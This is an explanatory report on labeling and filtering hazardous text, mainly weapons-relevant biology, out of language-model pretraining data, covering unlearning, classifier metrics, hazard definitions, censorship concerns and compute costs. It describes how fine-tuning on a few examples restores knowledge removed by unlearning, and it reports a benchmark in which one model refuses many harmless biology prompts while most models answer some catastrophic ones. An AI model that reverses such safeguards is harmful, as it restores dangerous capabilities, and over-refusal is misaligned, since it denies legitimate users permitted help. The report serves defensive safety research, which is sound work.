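# How much labeling of hazardous data is enough to shape what large models learn

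## Why label hazardous text before a model is trained?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developers build a neural network, a web of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths called weights or parameters. The model gains its abilities as a training procedure adjusts these weights using examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into stages. The largest is pretraining, in which the network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. Most of a model's knowledge of subjects such as French cooking or virology comes from pretraining, so it depends on what is in the corpus, the body of training text. Some of that text may be hazardous, such as details of how to make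 a virus more transmissible, and a developer may not want the model to learn it. Labeling identifies such text so that the developer can treat it differently from the rest.

The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in a document it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really follows: about 0.7 if that probability was one half, about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The training software then computes the gradient, which tells it, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

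θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss on the current batch of text, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. The rule does not distinguish hazardous text from harmless text, so a virology protocol and a bread recipe update the same weights by the same arithmetic.

### Why removal after training is weak

Training on everything and removing the dangerous knowledge afterwards, which is called unlearning, would be cheaper than labeling the text first, but the knowledge can be restored. A widely used method, RMU, adjusts a finished model so that hazardous text produces scrambled activity inside the network while other text is processed much as before. The model then does badly on hazardous questions, but a short further round of training, called fine-tuning, brings the knowledge back. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*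 (2026), as few as ten unrelated examples restore most of the hazardous capabilities of a model treated with RMU. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) showed that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. They applied unlearning to facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, then retrained the model on four fifths of those facts and tested it on the rest. The model recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining.

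Better unlearning of the same kind would probably not help much. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested the ideal case in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone, then trained the first to copy the second's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the model originally trained on both languages learned it much faster. A randomly initialized network trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. A developer can therefore make removal last by transferring an unlearned model's behavior into new or heavily damaged weights, but at its most robust setting, their method for doing this used 60–80% of the compute (the amount of calculation) needed to train again from scratch.

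The basic reason to label hazardous text early is that text kept out of training leaves no knowledge in the model for later fine-tuning to restore. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from models trained on Wikipedia and then fine-tuned them on biology. The model treated with RMU, an unlearning method applied after training, returned to the ordinary model's level after 50 fine-tuning steps. A model trained without articles on biology and neighboring fields took 350 steps.

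Removing text before training does not guarantee this advantage, though. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) deleted the most medical fifth of a corpus and measured how much medical text a one-billion-parameter model then needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. It needed only 0.10 million tokens, and adding RMU to the same filtering raised that to just 0.15 million. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a theoretical case in which training excluded a dataset completely and a single fine-tuning step still recovered what was missing. Early removal gives a developer a better starting point than late removal, but how much better depends on what the labels catch and on how much a model can learn about the same subject from the remaining text.

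### Labels, classifiers and their errors

A label records whether a document, or a single token, counts as hazardous. People can assign labels, but no team can read a whole pretraining corpus. Developers therefore use a classifier, a program that scores how likely each document or token is to be hazardous. They treat anything that scores above a threshold they choose as hazardous.

Suppose that 100 documents include 10 hazardous ones, and that a classifier flags 12.

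| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the classifier flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The other two are false negatives, or misses. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, here 8 of 12, or 67%. The other four are harmless documents flagged by mistake, or false positives. The classifier gets 94 of the 100 documents right, but that number is nearly useless because a program that flagged nothing would get 90 right.

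F1 combines recall and precision as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.73 in this case. It weights both kinds of error equally, which a developer worried about weapons may not want. Suppose a lower threshold flags 25 documents, including all 10 hazardous ones. Recall rises to 100%, precision drops to 40%, and F1 falls to 0.57. The lower threshold has a worse F1 even though it is the only one of the two that catches every hazardous document. This matters when reading the experiments because researchers often use F1 to pick the threshold. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) did so for its main results and studied other thresholds separately.

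### How to tell what a model has not learned

Researchers define the goal using a forget set, which is text whose knowledge the model should lack, and a retain set, which is text whose knowledge it should keep. Few of them use real weapons material, partly because small models know too little about it for a test to detect any difference. Rathi and Radford used medicine as the forget set and closely monitored biology, the part of the retain set most likely to be harmed.

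*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides a public test for larger models. Its published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which experts wrote to lie close to weapons-relevant knowledge without giving it away. Each question offers four answers, so a model that guesses scores 25%. In one of the paper's trials, unlearning cut a seven-billion-parameter model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The general-knowledge score is just as important, because a model that training has broken will also score about 25% on WMDP. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) cautions that low WMDP accuracy alone does not show selective forgetting. Deeb and Roger's experiment also shows that a low score right after unlearning does not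 mean the knowledge has gone.

WMDP measures knowledge, meaning facts and methods that a model can recall. Knowledge differs from capability, which Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, define informally as the ability to perform a particular type of task. Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to combine what it knows into the steps needed for a weapon. A model that lacks the knowledge may also be able to do the task once someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that models trained on filtered text could still use hazardous information placed in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. The same distinction affects labeling. Rathi and Radford wanted to remove any token that makes a model better at medicine, but they trained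 their classifier to find tokens *about* medicine, so it may miss influential tokens that don't look medical.

### Compute slowdown and compute ratio

Researchers usually report loss in smaller experiments, but differences in loss are hard to interpret. Each further reduction takes more compute than the last, so a gap of 0.1 can represent far more compute late in training than early. Researchers therefore convert loss into compute by estimating how much training an ordinary model, trained on all the text, would need to match the treated model's loss on the forget set.

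Suppose the treated model trained for 100,000 steps, and an ordinary model of the same size matches its forget-set loss after 50,000. The compute ratio is 50,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.5. The compute slowdown is the inverse, 2, which means the treated model needed twice as many steps to reach the same loss on this subject. A ratio of 0.01 is a slowdown of 100. A developer wants a low ratio, and therefore a high slowdown, on the forget set and a ratio close to 1 on the retain set.

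Figures from different papers are not directly comparable, because the papers derive the ordinary model's curve differently. Roland and colleagues fit a curve to the loss of a single ordinary run as training proceeds, then find the step at which it matched the treated model. Rathi and Radford train ordinary models of several sizes to completion and interpolate between their final losses. The two methods can give different answers for the same treated model, because a large model stopped early and a small model trained to the end can reach the same loss with quite different amounts of compute. The meaning of "slowdown" also varies. The formula for it in Rathi and Radford's appendix is what Roland and colleagues call the compute ratio, but the slowdown of 7,000 that Rathi and Radford report for their largest model is the inverse of that ratio.

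Even perfect labels can't bring the compute ratio to zero in practice, because the remaining text still teaches grammar and a good deal of general knowledge. Roland and colleagues trained a model on synthetic children's stories, leaving out all those about deadlines, and it still had a compute ratio of 0.65 on the omitted stories. A ratio is therefore most informative when compared with that of a perfectly filtered model on the same data.

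### What a developer can do with a label

The simplest way to handle a flagged document is to delete it. O'Brien and colleagues did this before training and replaced the deleted documents with other text, so that filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of tokens. Deletion is easy to carry out and explain, but it is coarse, because a long article with one hazardous paragraph must be either kept whole or deleted along with all its harmless text.

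Models can learn from short passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through them. This is an argument for labeling individual tokens, which allows two finer treatments. In loss masking, the model reads the flagged tokens as context for what follows, but the training software discards the gradient from predicting them. Alternatively, the developer can also hide the tokens from the model by replacing each one with a neutral placeholder. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still form some understanding of the words it reads. Hiding the tokens prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

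A developer can also keep the flagged text in the training data and use gradient routing, which lets that text update only a set-aside part of the network. The developer can later switch that part off, so one training run yields both a restricted model for the public and a full one for, say, vetted biosecurity researchers.

Glarou and Jaggi use flagged text as a negative example. After deleting the most medical fifth of the corpus, they updated the weights once every 50 training steps to raise the loss on some of the deleted documents. Their one-billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model, about 20 times as many as with deletion alone. The relative gain is large, but 2.09 million tokens is only roughly a hundredth of one percent of the tokens used in pretraining.

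### Two meanings of "few labels"

Claims that a method needs few labels can refer to two quite different situations.

One approach, full filtering, uses a small labeled sample to train a classifier that helps screen every document in the corpus. Rathi and Radford trained theirs on 8.2 million tokens drawn from 128,000 documents and ran it over the whole pretraining corpus. O'Brien and colleagues used 198,184 labeled documents to train a classifier for a corpus of about 550 billion tokens; a keyword list cleared most documents, and the classifier could review the rest. The weakness of full filtering is that any hazardous text the classifier misses goes into training as ordinary text.

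In the other case, called sparse labeling, much of the hazardous text never receives a label, and the training method has to work without those labels. Shilov and colleagues sort a corpus into text that is confidently hazardous, text that is confidently harmless, and an unlabeled remainder that may contain either. Lee and colleagues use even fewer labels. In their language experiment, about half of the training text was Korean, the subject to remove, and the unlearning step used labels on less than 0.01% of the data. A filter that deleted only those labeled documents would have removed almost none of the Korean text.

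A filter run on the full corpus with 80% recall leaves a fifth of the hazardous text in place, and so does a developer who labels four fifths of it and stops. However, the remaining text may differ. A developer who stops early can leave a random portion unlabeled, which resembles the labeled part. A classifier tends to miss unusual documents, such as those in odd formats, rare languages, or vocabulary that its sample did not cover. Percentages reported in different papers also measure different things. When Roland and colleagues test "50%" labeling, they mean half of all the training data, including harmless text. The "undiscovered" share that Shilov and colleagues report counts only hazardous text that nobody labeled.

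## Which text counts as hazardous when the same knowledge has good uses?

Recall and precision can't be measured until someone has defined what counts as hazardous. Two teams with different definitions could test the same classifier on the same corpus and report different recall. Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine shows how many decisions a definition can involve. They based it mainly on the topics in three sets of medical test questions. Virology, human physiology, disease and the pharmaceutical industry counted as medicine, while epidemiology, psychiatry, pregnancy and healthcare policy did not. Flagging a page on depression was therefore a mistake. An article about a measles epidemic could be labeled either way, because the definition included disease but excluded epidemiology.

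### Who writes the definition, and how

The simplest approach is to ask experts for a list of topics. The biology part of WMDP covers six: bioweapons and bioterrorism, enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential, dual-use virology, viral vectors, reverse genetics (rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence), and ways of widening access to dangerous agents. Most of these are also ordinary research fields. Viral vectors, for example, are viruses that researchers modify to carry genes into cells, and gene therapies and some vaccines depend on them.

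A topic list can also shape later work that borrows it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a filter that Anthropic built to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labeled documents for testing their classifiers, so they used a language model's answers to WMDP questions as hazardous documents and its answers to ordinary science questions as harmless ones. They then used WMDP again to measure what the filtered models knew. A hazard missing from WMDP would not show up in either test.

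The classifiers that worked best followed a written policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution. A large model prompted to flag any text that violated the constitution reached an F1 of 0.96 on the synthetic documents. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labeled examples reached 0.94 and took little enough compute to scan the whole corpus. When the researchers added the prompted model as a second step, models trained on the resulting data unexpectedly did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained with no filter at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from synthetic ones, and that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a prompt, though a model can learn it from labeled examples. If harm is easier to show than to describe, part of the working definition exists only in the examples, and nobody could predict from the constitution alone exactly what the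 filter will remove.

Other researchers use an entire field as a stand-in, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine and Shilov and colleagues did with biology. Such fields supply plenty of text and are fairly easy to tell apart from other fields. But only some virology is relevant to weapons, and a classifier that can separate medicine from physics may still fail to separate a hazardous virology paper from a harmless one. Removing a whole field can also leave a model less able to make distinctions within it. Rathi and Radford found that small models trained on token-filtered text could tell medical text from other text about as well as an ordinary model, but were much worse at telling neurology papers from papers on infectious disease. Similarly, a model trained without any virology may not reliably refuse dangerous virology questions while attempting safe ones.

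### Grades of hazard

Some recent proposals grade text by hazard instead of drawing a single line. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) divide biology into three sets, each with its own policy. The narrowest covers knowledge that poses catastrophic risks, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens or get around the screening of DNA orders, and they would remove it from pretraining data. The middle set covers dual-use research with notable potential for misuse, including general methods of virus engineering, and they would open it to verified scientists. They would leave everything else open to all.

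Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 test prompts for these sets, and the team admitted a prompt only after three rounds of review and a consensus. When the team tested 52 models, many of the errors on harmless questions fell near the boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts in the two restricted sets but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, and its mistaken refusals clustered in themes that the specialists had placed close to the boundary. Models also erred in the other direction, and most of them answered every prompt in one of the catastrophic themes. The experiment tested refusals, but a pretraining filter built on the same grades would have to separate documents at the same boundary. That task might be harder, because a filter has to handle every document, while Marshall and colleagues could leave out prompts on which their experts disagreed.

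*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels for pathogen data, ranked by what an AI model could be expected to learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access |
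| 2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or evade detection | Accredited users |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans transmissible, virulent or resistant to immunity and treatment | Approval of each use |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural strains | Screening in advance |

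The levels apply to newly created data, such as gene sequences and laboratory measurements, which mainly train specialized biological models. A language model's corpus consists largely of existing prose, so a developer could borrow the ranking principle but not the levels. The levels also aren't ready to apply. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize existing US rules for requiring scientists to judge whether a danger is "reasonably anticipated", because this leaves too much to local judgment. Their levels use the same phrase, but they want an expert board to translate them into objective rules that name virus families, data types and quantities. They would also lift the restrictions on any pathogen that was causing a significant outbreak. That would be awkward for a pretraining filter, because a model trained on the filtered data would still lack the removed knowledge after the restrictions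 were lifted.

How dangerous knowledge is depends partly on who has it and what resources they have. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) rates protein design as a moderate risk on its own, but a greater one when the user is an insider, can have the designs synthesized, or has a system that runs experiments by itself. A classifier can't detect these factors from the text of a paper on protein design.

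### Why good and bad uses are hard to separate

Rathi and Radford point out that only the surrounding words show whether "virus" refers to biology or computer security, so their classifier reads in both directions. Context can resolve that ambiguity, but even a classifier that interprets a passage of dual-use knowledge correctly can't determine who will use it. For example, virologists have made weakened vaccine strains by passaging, which means passing viruses repeatedly through cells or animals. Marshall and colleagues place detailed information on passaging in their middle set because it could be misused.

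The same overlap appears in what models learn. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors fine-tuned it on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. That prediction could help a vaccine maker update a vaccine or an attacker defeat one. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives an example outside biology, coding skill, which is highly valuable commercially and also useful for cyberattacks.

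Hazardous and useful material are often mixed within the same document. In Rathi and Radford's corpus of educational web pages, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, while 37% were more than one-tenth medical. Deleting whole documents therefore removes useful text too, but even their token-level filter slightly lowered biology scores.

Rewriting is an alternative to deletion. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scores text by how harmful it is, then generates rephrased versions that explain the harm and keep historical or scientific facts. This works for a racist speech, because a reader can understand the speech without endorsing it. It helps much less with a laboratory protocol, because a version that keeps the method still teaches it, and a version that omits the method removes that knowledge just as deletion would.

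### Topic and influence

A classifier trained to find a topic can miss text that builds a capability, and the update rule for training shows why. Suppose the model takes one training step on a document d. Its weights move by −η∇L(d), where L(d) is the loss on that document, so the loss on a hazardous question q changes by approximately

ΔL(q) ≈ −η ∇L(q) · ∇L(d)

The dot product on the right is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, which means the step that makes the model better at predicting d also makes it better at answering q. The formula doesn't depend on the topic, so training on a guide to keeping cell cultures alive might lower the loss on a question about growing a pathogen, even if the guide never mentions one. A news story about an anthrax attack might contain every word on a blocklist but no technical information.

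Data-attribution methods try to estimate this effect directly. Influence functions, a well-known family of these methods, estimate how a trained model's answers would change if one training example had counted slightly more. They start from the same product of gradients and adjust it for the curvature of the loss, because a step of a given size matters more in some directions than in others. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work that found influence can vary substantially between tokens in a single document. Both they and Chen and colleagues suggest using attribution to choose what to filter, but neither team tried it. More modestly, a developer could use attribution to audit a classifier by ranking the documents it passed by their estimated influence on answers to hazardous questions and having experts read the top of the list.

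Attribution requires a model that already has some of the hazardous capability, since otherwise there is little to trace, and computing gradients for a whole corpus takes far more compute than running a small classifier over it. It also does not settle the dual-use problem. A good molecular biology textbook would probably have a strong influence on a model's answers to both vaccine and weapons questions. A developer could compare the two influences to see how much useful knowledge a deletion would sacrifice, but someone would still have to decide whether to delete the text.

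Bloomfield and colleagues face the same difficulty because they assume that data mainly teach capabilities close to the data's content. Their levels therefore put the tightest controls on measurements of what viruses do. Yet they note that several models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive, and they accept that the levels would need revision if models can generalize this well from less restricted data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the question of whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from data that a filter has approved as benign.

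### Broad fields and narrow behaviors

Evidence on what filtering can remove makes it harder to define hazardous text. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering broad domains of knowledge seems to limit harmful capabilities more effectively than filtering for narrower behaviors. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* similarly concludes that removing text on entire scientific or engineering domains can produce durable safeguards, but removing text linked to simpler tendencies, such as toxicity, or to niche scientific topics does not.

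O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering failed for toxicity because a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, so withholding particular facts would not stop it. The model also learns insulting words from ordinary text. Building a weapon, by contrast, takes technical details that a model cannot easily improvise.

The failure with niche scientific topics is more troubling because biosecurity experts most want to remove those topics. Marshall and colleagues describe their catastrophic set as a minute proportion of biomedical knowledge. A filter that narrow would spare nearly all useful research, but the model might use neighboring text to reconstruct what was removed. A broader filter makes reconstruction harder but also removes more useful research. The evidence for this trade-off is still weak because it comes from comparing studies that differ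 in much more than filter breadth, and because developers often do not report how much text they removed.

### What harm filters remove in practice

Filtering can also have side effects for particular groups of people. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl, a public web archive. Software matched people's names in the text to a database that lists the gender and origin of 10.8 million individuals, which gave about 128,000 mentions per sample. The study uses "postcolonial" for people from formerly colonized countries and members of some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

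| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of obscene words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of hate-speech terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| fastText (hate speech) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
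| Similarity to popular web pages | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the word lists and toxicity classifiers always remove women at a higher rate than men. Their figures mostly support this. Each of the five filters removes a group of women most often, but the hate-speech list removed slightly more mentions of postcolonial men than of Western women, and the differences for Perspective are tiny. Pornography explains part of the gap, since the occupation removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor.

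The filters also differed in which sentences they flagged as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText flagged. The two filters based on similarity to well-regarded text removed far more material, yet the Wikipedia version kept about nine in ten of the sentences that the other filters flagged as harmful.

None of these tools detects weapons knowledge, so the percentages do not apply to a virology filter, but the method does. Before deleting anything, a developer could count which diseases, countries or research fields appear most often in the documents a biology filter would remove, and check whether a second filter written for the same purpose would remove the same documents.

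### The censorship objection

A developer can use the same software to remove pathogen protocols or accounts of a massacre from training data. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that methods for making models safe can promote whatever values their user chooses, and that they are already used for censorship. They cite reporting that Chinese AI companies filter out "problematic" information and build lists of keywords that conflict with official values. Pretraining filters are particularly effective for censorship because a model cannot supply information it never learned unless someone adds it later. Censorship can also spread to models whose developers did not intend it. Studies have found that Western models give censored answers when prompted in simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the Chinese government's influence on the text available for training.

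The best reply is that a censor gains little from research on weapons filters. Governments can ban foreign models, hide instructions in a prompt, or use a program that blocks certain outputs. The last two are far cheaper than pretraining filters, which Ball and Hackemann themselves rate as the most expensive and technically demanding of the methods they compare. Abandoning weapons filters would therefore remove a safeguard while doing little to hinder a determined government. Ball and Hackemann do not want to stop the research either.

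This reply does not cover everything. Keywords can remove a name or an event, but better classifiers make it easier to remove a viewpoint. Users may also never notice a gap in what a model knows, though they can see a refusal. The case for weapons filters is therefore much stronger when outsiders can check what the filters remove. Ball and Hackemann call for disclosure at least to independent auditors, standard tests for suppressed information, and enough competing models that users can go elsewhere. Publishing everything about a weapons filter would be unwise, since a precise account of its gaps could help an attacker. For safety, Marshall and colleagues did not name the catastrophic theme that most models answered. Confidential audits can ease this conflict between disclosure and security in countries with independent institutions, but they offer little protection where the government is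 the censor.

### Trusted access

If a developer can only keep or delete a document, every decision about dual-use text harms someone. Trusted access adds another option, in which the public gets a model without the knowledge and vetted users get one with it. Rathi and Radford suggest this for closed models, whose weights stay with the developer. They expect that the developer could create the second model reasonably efficiently by training the filtered model on the dual-use text, though this would still be quite expensive for an attacker. Gradient routing could instead produce both versions in a single training run.

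Trusted access changes how accurate the labels need to be. When a filter wrongly flags a harmless virology paper, a vetted virologist can still use the knowledge in it through the trusted-access model. The developer can therefore choose a lower flagging threshold for the public model, with less harm to science than if the text were removed from every model.

Deciding whom to trust is the hard part. Marshall and colleagues warn that users may share or fake credentials, that institutions differ in how well they oversee their staff, and that confirming someone's identity does not reveal their intentions. Vetting can also be slow. Bloomfield and colleagues describe committees at the US National Institutes of Health that take months to consider requests for human genetic data, with little or no chance of appeal. Bloomfield's group wants guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. For the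 most sensitive data, they would have researchers run their code in a secure computing environment and take out only checked results. These arrangements suit scientists at established institutions, but an independent researcher with an equally good purpose might have access only to the public model.

Trusted access also depends on the developer keeping control of the full model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and nobody can vet the users, so developers of open-weight models still have to decide which dual-use text to leave out for everyone.

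## What does it cost to label a whole training corpus?

Running a classifier over an entire corpus usually takes less than 1% of the compute needed to train a large model. Preparing the labels, checking them, and training test models to see whether the filter works can cost much more than running the classifier.

### A rule of thumb for compute

A network uses each of its weights about once for every token it reads, in one multiplication and one addition. Reading D tokens with N parameters therefore takes about 2ND operations. Training must also compute the gradient, which takes about twice as much work as reading, so it needs about 6ND operations in all. A classifier with n parameters only has to read. If it reads a share e of the corpus, it needs about 2neD operations, so

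scoring cost ÷ training cost ≈ 2neD ÷ 6ND = ne ÷ 3N

The ratio of labeling compute to training compute doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, because both grow in proportion to the number of tokens. It depends only on the classifier's size relative to the model and the share of the text the classifier has to process.

| Classifier | Model in training | Share of text read | Scoring as a share of training compute |
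|---|---|---|---|
| 395 million parameters | 6.9 billion | 100% | 1.9% |
| 395 million | 6.9 billion | 8.4% | 0.16% |
| 395 million | 400 billion | 100% | 0.03% |
| 32 billion | 400 billion | 100% | 2.7% |
| 9 billion | 1.8 billion | 100% | 167% |

The last row matches the case of Rathi and Radford, who labeled their sample with a nine-billion-parameter model. They call running it over the whole corpus prohibitively expensive, and by this estimate it would have taken more compute than training their largest model. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. For those models, N counts only the weights used, so scoring takes more compute relative to training than the total size suggests.

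Labeling individual tokens takes little extra compute, because the classifier computes a result at every position anyway. However, it can make e harder to keep low. Most documents in Rathi and Radford's corpus contained some medical tokens, so even a perfect preliminary check could have let less than a quarter of the documents skip a closer reading. With a narrower target, more documents could skip it.

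### How a two-stage filter works

O'Brien and colleagues kept e low with a keyword list. They started from 15,231 papers that WMDP's creators had collected as relevant to biological weapons. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to extract scientific terms from each paper that were unlikely to appear in ordinary text. They then used it to classify whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. Finally, they kept only the terms that appeared often enough in the hazardous papers compared with general biology papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, including "phlebovirus", a group of viruses, and "viral assembly".

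Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data. Text searches on ordinary processors cleared 91.58% of the 410 million pretraining documents this way. The remaining 8.42% went to ModernBERT-Large, a 395-million-parameter network that the team had fine-tuned to recognize hazardous biology. It can read at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so the software split longer documents into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama to help prepare the filter, but they did not need a large language model for the main filtering run.

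The full pipeline took an estimated 0.83% of training compute, about five times the 0.16% in the table above. The paper's breakdown covers both pretraining and annealing, a short final phase of training on selected, higher-quality text.

| Job | Operations (× 10¹⁹) | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Writing extra training documents with Llama | 13.3 | 0.42% |
| Labeling web documents with Llama | 4.5 | 0.14% |
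| Training ModernBERT | 0.6 | 0.02% |
| Scoring the pretraining text | 6.9 | 0.22% |
| Scoring the annealing text | 0.8 | 0.02% |
| Total | 26.2 | 0.83% |

More than two thirds of the compute went into preparing the classifier, which the formula leaves out. Scoring also took about twice as many operations as the formula predicts, probably because long documents are more likely to contain two listed terms, so 8.4% of the documents held more than 8.4% of the text. O'Brien and colleagues measured training at 8.32ND operations instead of 6ND, mainly because their software recomputed intermediate results to save memory. The extra training compute made the filter's share smaller, which partly offsets the first two differences.

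The compute needed to prepare the classifier does not grow with the corpus. In a training run with 100 times the compute, preparing the same classifier would take about 0.006% of training compute instead of 0.59%. Using the keyword list alone on the pretraining text and ModernBERT only on the annealing text lowered the total for preparation and labeling to 0.61% of training compute, but it meant deleting every pretraining document that the list caught, including the harmless ones.

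The filter took much more hardware time than its operation count suggests. It ran for about 1.5 days on 80 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used to train AI. That is 2,880 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip used for one hour), or 18% of the roughly 15,632 GPU-hours needed to train one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models. At the speed the team reached in training, 80 chips could have done the scoring operations in about half an hour. The rest of the time probably went to text searches, moving data, and chips working below capacity. Better engineering could presumably remove much of this overhead, but a developer who budgets from the operation count alone may badly underestimate the hardware time needed.

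### Why large models label a sample and small ones label the corpus

Chen and colleagues tried several labeling methods with very different costs. The cheapest was string matching, which measured how densely a document mentioned names from a list of dangerous items. Next was fastText, a simple program that learns a set of numbers for each word and word pair and combines them into a score, mostly ignoring word order. FastText cost orders of magnitude less than their small fine-tuned language model, which was much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model at the time.

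The most expensive methods relied on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. The researchers prompted it with their policy. They also compared how well two versions of a model, one of them specialized in hazardous text, predicted a document. If the specialized version did much better, the document was probably hazardous. Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so the researchers used the small model for the full scan.

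The usual compromise is to have a large model label a sample and then train a small model to imitate it. The company Essential AI did this for *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a corpus of 23.6 billion documents labeled by subject, type of page and quality. A 32-billion-parameter model could label 1.4 documents per second on each GPU, so it would have needed about 4.7 million GPU-hours for the whole corpus. Essential AI had it label 104.6 million documents, which at that speed took at least 21,000 GPU-hours, and then fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter model on those labels. The small model labeled the whole corpus in about 90,000 GPU-hours. The sample could probably have been smaller, since the small model agreed with other labelers about as well after training on 12 billion tokens as after 82 billion.

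Only part of the saving came from making the model smaller. With the original instructions and answer format, the half-billion-parameter model was only 3.6 times as fast as one 64 times its size, because both spent much of their time writing their answers. Essential AI shortened the average answer from 791 tokens to 51, which made the small model ten times faster. Removing the instructions from its input brought it to 70 documents per second, and a version that produced scores without writing any text reached 189. The formula assumes that the classifier writes no text, so it underestimates the cost of any classifier that writes out its answer.

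A small classifier can also outperform a larger one when its training suits the task. Rathi and Radford trained a 65-million-parameter network on educational web pages, and it identified medical tokens slightly better than ModernBERT-Large, which is six times its size. They trained their final classifier, with 224 million parameters, from scratch. This required extra compute once but kept the compute per document low.

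A cheap first stage saves money only if it clears most of the corpus without missing much. In Essential AI's tests, a basic fastText classifier had to pass on 47.9% of documents to catch 98.5% of known mathematics pages, so a more expensive second stage would have had to process almost half the corpus. Subject labels from the 32-billion-parameter model caught 98.0% of those pages while keeping only 0.5% of documents. The comparison is somewhat unfair to fastText, because Essential AI did not use the standard techniques for improving its recall, but it still shows why a developer should measure e for the hazard in question before relying on O'Brien and colleagues' 8.4%.

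### Published costs for very large corpora

Most published figures for scanning trillions of tokens come from projects that classified documents by quality or subject matter, not weapons knowledge. They are still useful guides because a classifier of a given size takes about the same time to read a document whatever it is trained to detect. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of scoring 15 trillion tokens with a language-model classifier and with fastText. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained models that describe each document by 18 properties, including its subject, reasoning depth and safety.

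| Project | Method | Text covered | Hardware time |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Keyword list, then a 395-million-parameter classifier | 550 billion tokens | 2,880 H100-hours |
| Wang and colleagues | Language-model classifier | 15 trillion tokens | about 6,000 H100-hours |
| Wang and colleagues | fastText | 15 trillion tokens | 80,000 CPU-hours |
| *Essential-Web v1.0* | Half-billion-parameter model writing 12 kinds of label | 24 trillion tokens | about 90,000 MI300X-hours |
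| Idahl and colleagues | Four-billion-parameter model writing 18 kinds of label | about 500 million documents | about 13,800 A100-hours |

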